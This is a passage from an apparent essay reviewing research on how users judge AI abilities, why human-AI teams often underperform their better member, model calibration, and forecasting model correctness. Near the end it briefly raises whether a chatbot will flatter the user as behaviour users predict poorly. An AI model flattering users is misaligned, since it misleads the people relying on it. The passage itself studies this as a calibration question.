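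The same assumption can also put people off a useful system. If a parent asks a chatbot which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about baby food is as useless as one about where to install the seat, but stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. After seeing reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after seeing equally useless but stranger ones.

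### Expectations of newer systems

People are not always less willing to use an AI tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails at hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones made no significant difference to the bids.

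Anthis and colleagues suggest that how well people judge a tool depends partly on whether its limits match their expectations and partly on how clearly they can see those limits. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know this and so don't misjudge them. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of failure may have been easy to spot.

It is harder to learn the limits of a system that does many different things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates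 in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

Ten rounds of a task give people more evidence than one answer does, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that, for most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one doesn't change people's beliefs about how it will do on the other. Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational, and it was unhelpful in their experiment because they had set the three accuracies separately. But outside the laboratory, a model good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over makes sense.

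People also misjudge how much time AI will save them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, participants expected a chatbot to save 56 seconds on short everyday tasks, but it saved about 7. On the easiest tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing the prompt took time. After doing two tasks with AI, people became more convinced that it was faster and chose it for 45% of later easy tasks, compared with 28% for people who had done the first two without AI.

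### Why teams often do worse than their better member

Someone who works with an AI has to judge each of its answers as well as its general abilities. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on teams of a person and an AI. They compared each team with the person alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the comparison for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. The effects below are in standard deviations.

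| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Working with AI helps people on average, but the team usually does worse than its better member would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, teams beat the better member by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that teams lost on decisions and gained on creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

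The 2026 figure for the better member comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between studies. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case from the 2024 analysis in which a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone. The AI was right 73% of the time by itself, the person 55%, and the two together 69%. If the person had the final say, then in every 100 decisions they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong only 12% of the time, so someone who always knew which to trust would be right 88% of the time.

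Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. Perhaps this is because people then only have to predict which kinds of work the AI does well, rather than judge every answer. But the finding is a correlation across studies, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Ilievski and colleagues argue that alignment at the level of outputs is generally enough for people and models to work together effectively. This means that the model's outputs fit human concepts, even if the model doesn't reach them as a person would. For example, a doctor can work with a model that names the right type of tumour, however it does so.

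They think more is necessary when the AI and the doctor disagree, as when the AI predicts tumour type 1 and the doctor diagnoses type 3. To find and correct the error, they need concepts and relations that both can use, which is alignment at the level of process. If the AI can indicate that it relied on the shape of the cells, the doctor can look at them again. If it indicates that it relied on a mark left by the scanner, the doctor can dismiss the prediction and help developers fix the model.

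The distinction is useful, but disagreement is also part of ordinary teamwork. If the doctor and the AI always gave the same diagnosis, the team would be no more accurate than either alone. The team benefits when they differ and the doctor knows which diagnosis to believe.

When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor can use shared concepts or the AI's track record to judge whether the AI is right. If later tests proved the AI right in 80 of 100 similar disagreements, the doctor has good reason to accept its diagnosis without understanding it. A track record is less useful for rare tumours, and it does not show anyone how to correct the model. Ilievski and colleagues' argument for shared concepts is stronger in those two respects.

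Explanations could supply the shared concepts, but only if they describe what actually led to the answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, human-AI teams improved more over the person working alone when the AI explained its answers. They do not report a similar gain relative to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

### Predictable models or better-informed users

Developers could train models to succeed and fail where people expect. This would help users immediately, but a model that makes the same mistakes as people is less useful as a partner. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes such correlated errors as shared blind spots. In the example with accuracies of 73% and 55%, if the AI were wrong only on questions the person also got wrong, the team could not score above 73% even if it always knew whom to trust.

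The alternative is to teach users what a model can do. This preserves the model's unusual strengths, but the lessons go out of date whenever developers release a new model. Users also can't be expected to discover everything themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that improvements may go unused if they occur in tasks that people no longer give the model.

A model could also warn users about its limits. If model B declined the single-variable problems, the user would get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, even if B became no more like a person. This works only if B can accurately predict which problems it will get wrong. Moore (2026) finds in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra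 estimated its chances of settling mathematical conjectures. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities.

Forecasts from outside the model may work better. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that models trained on records of past answers could predict whether another model would be right, and that there was little evidence that a model predicts its own accuracy better than other models can. A study in *Nature*, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), uses an "ability profile" of a model to predict how it will do on unfamiliar tasks.

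For high-stakes decisions, forecasts like these are a better basis for trust than a user's impression from a few answers. Making models more human-like is a poor substitute for such forecasts, because it can remove the differences that make a second opinion useful. The forecasts must still be tested on the user's kind of work, since their accuracy on questions from one source may not carry over to another.

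Predicting which questions a chatbot will answer correctly also does not show how it will behave, for example whether it will flatter the user. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that people predicted a chatbot's behaviour poorly from its instructions, and that their errors grew after ten minutes of talking to it. Users made better predictions when they were shown a display of the model's internal activity during the conversation.
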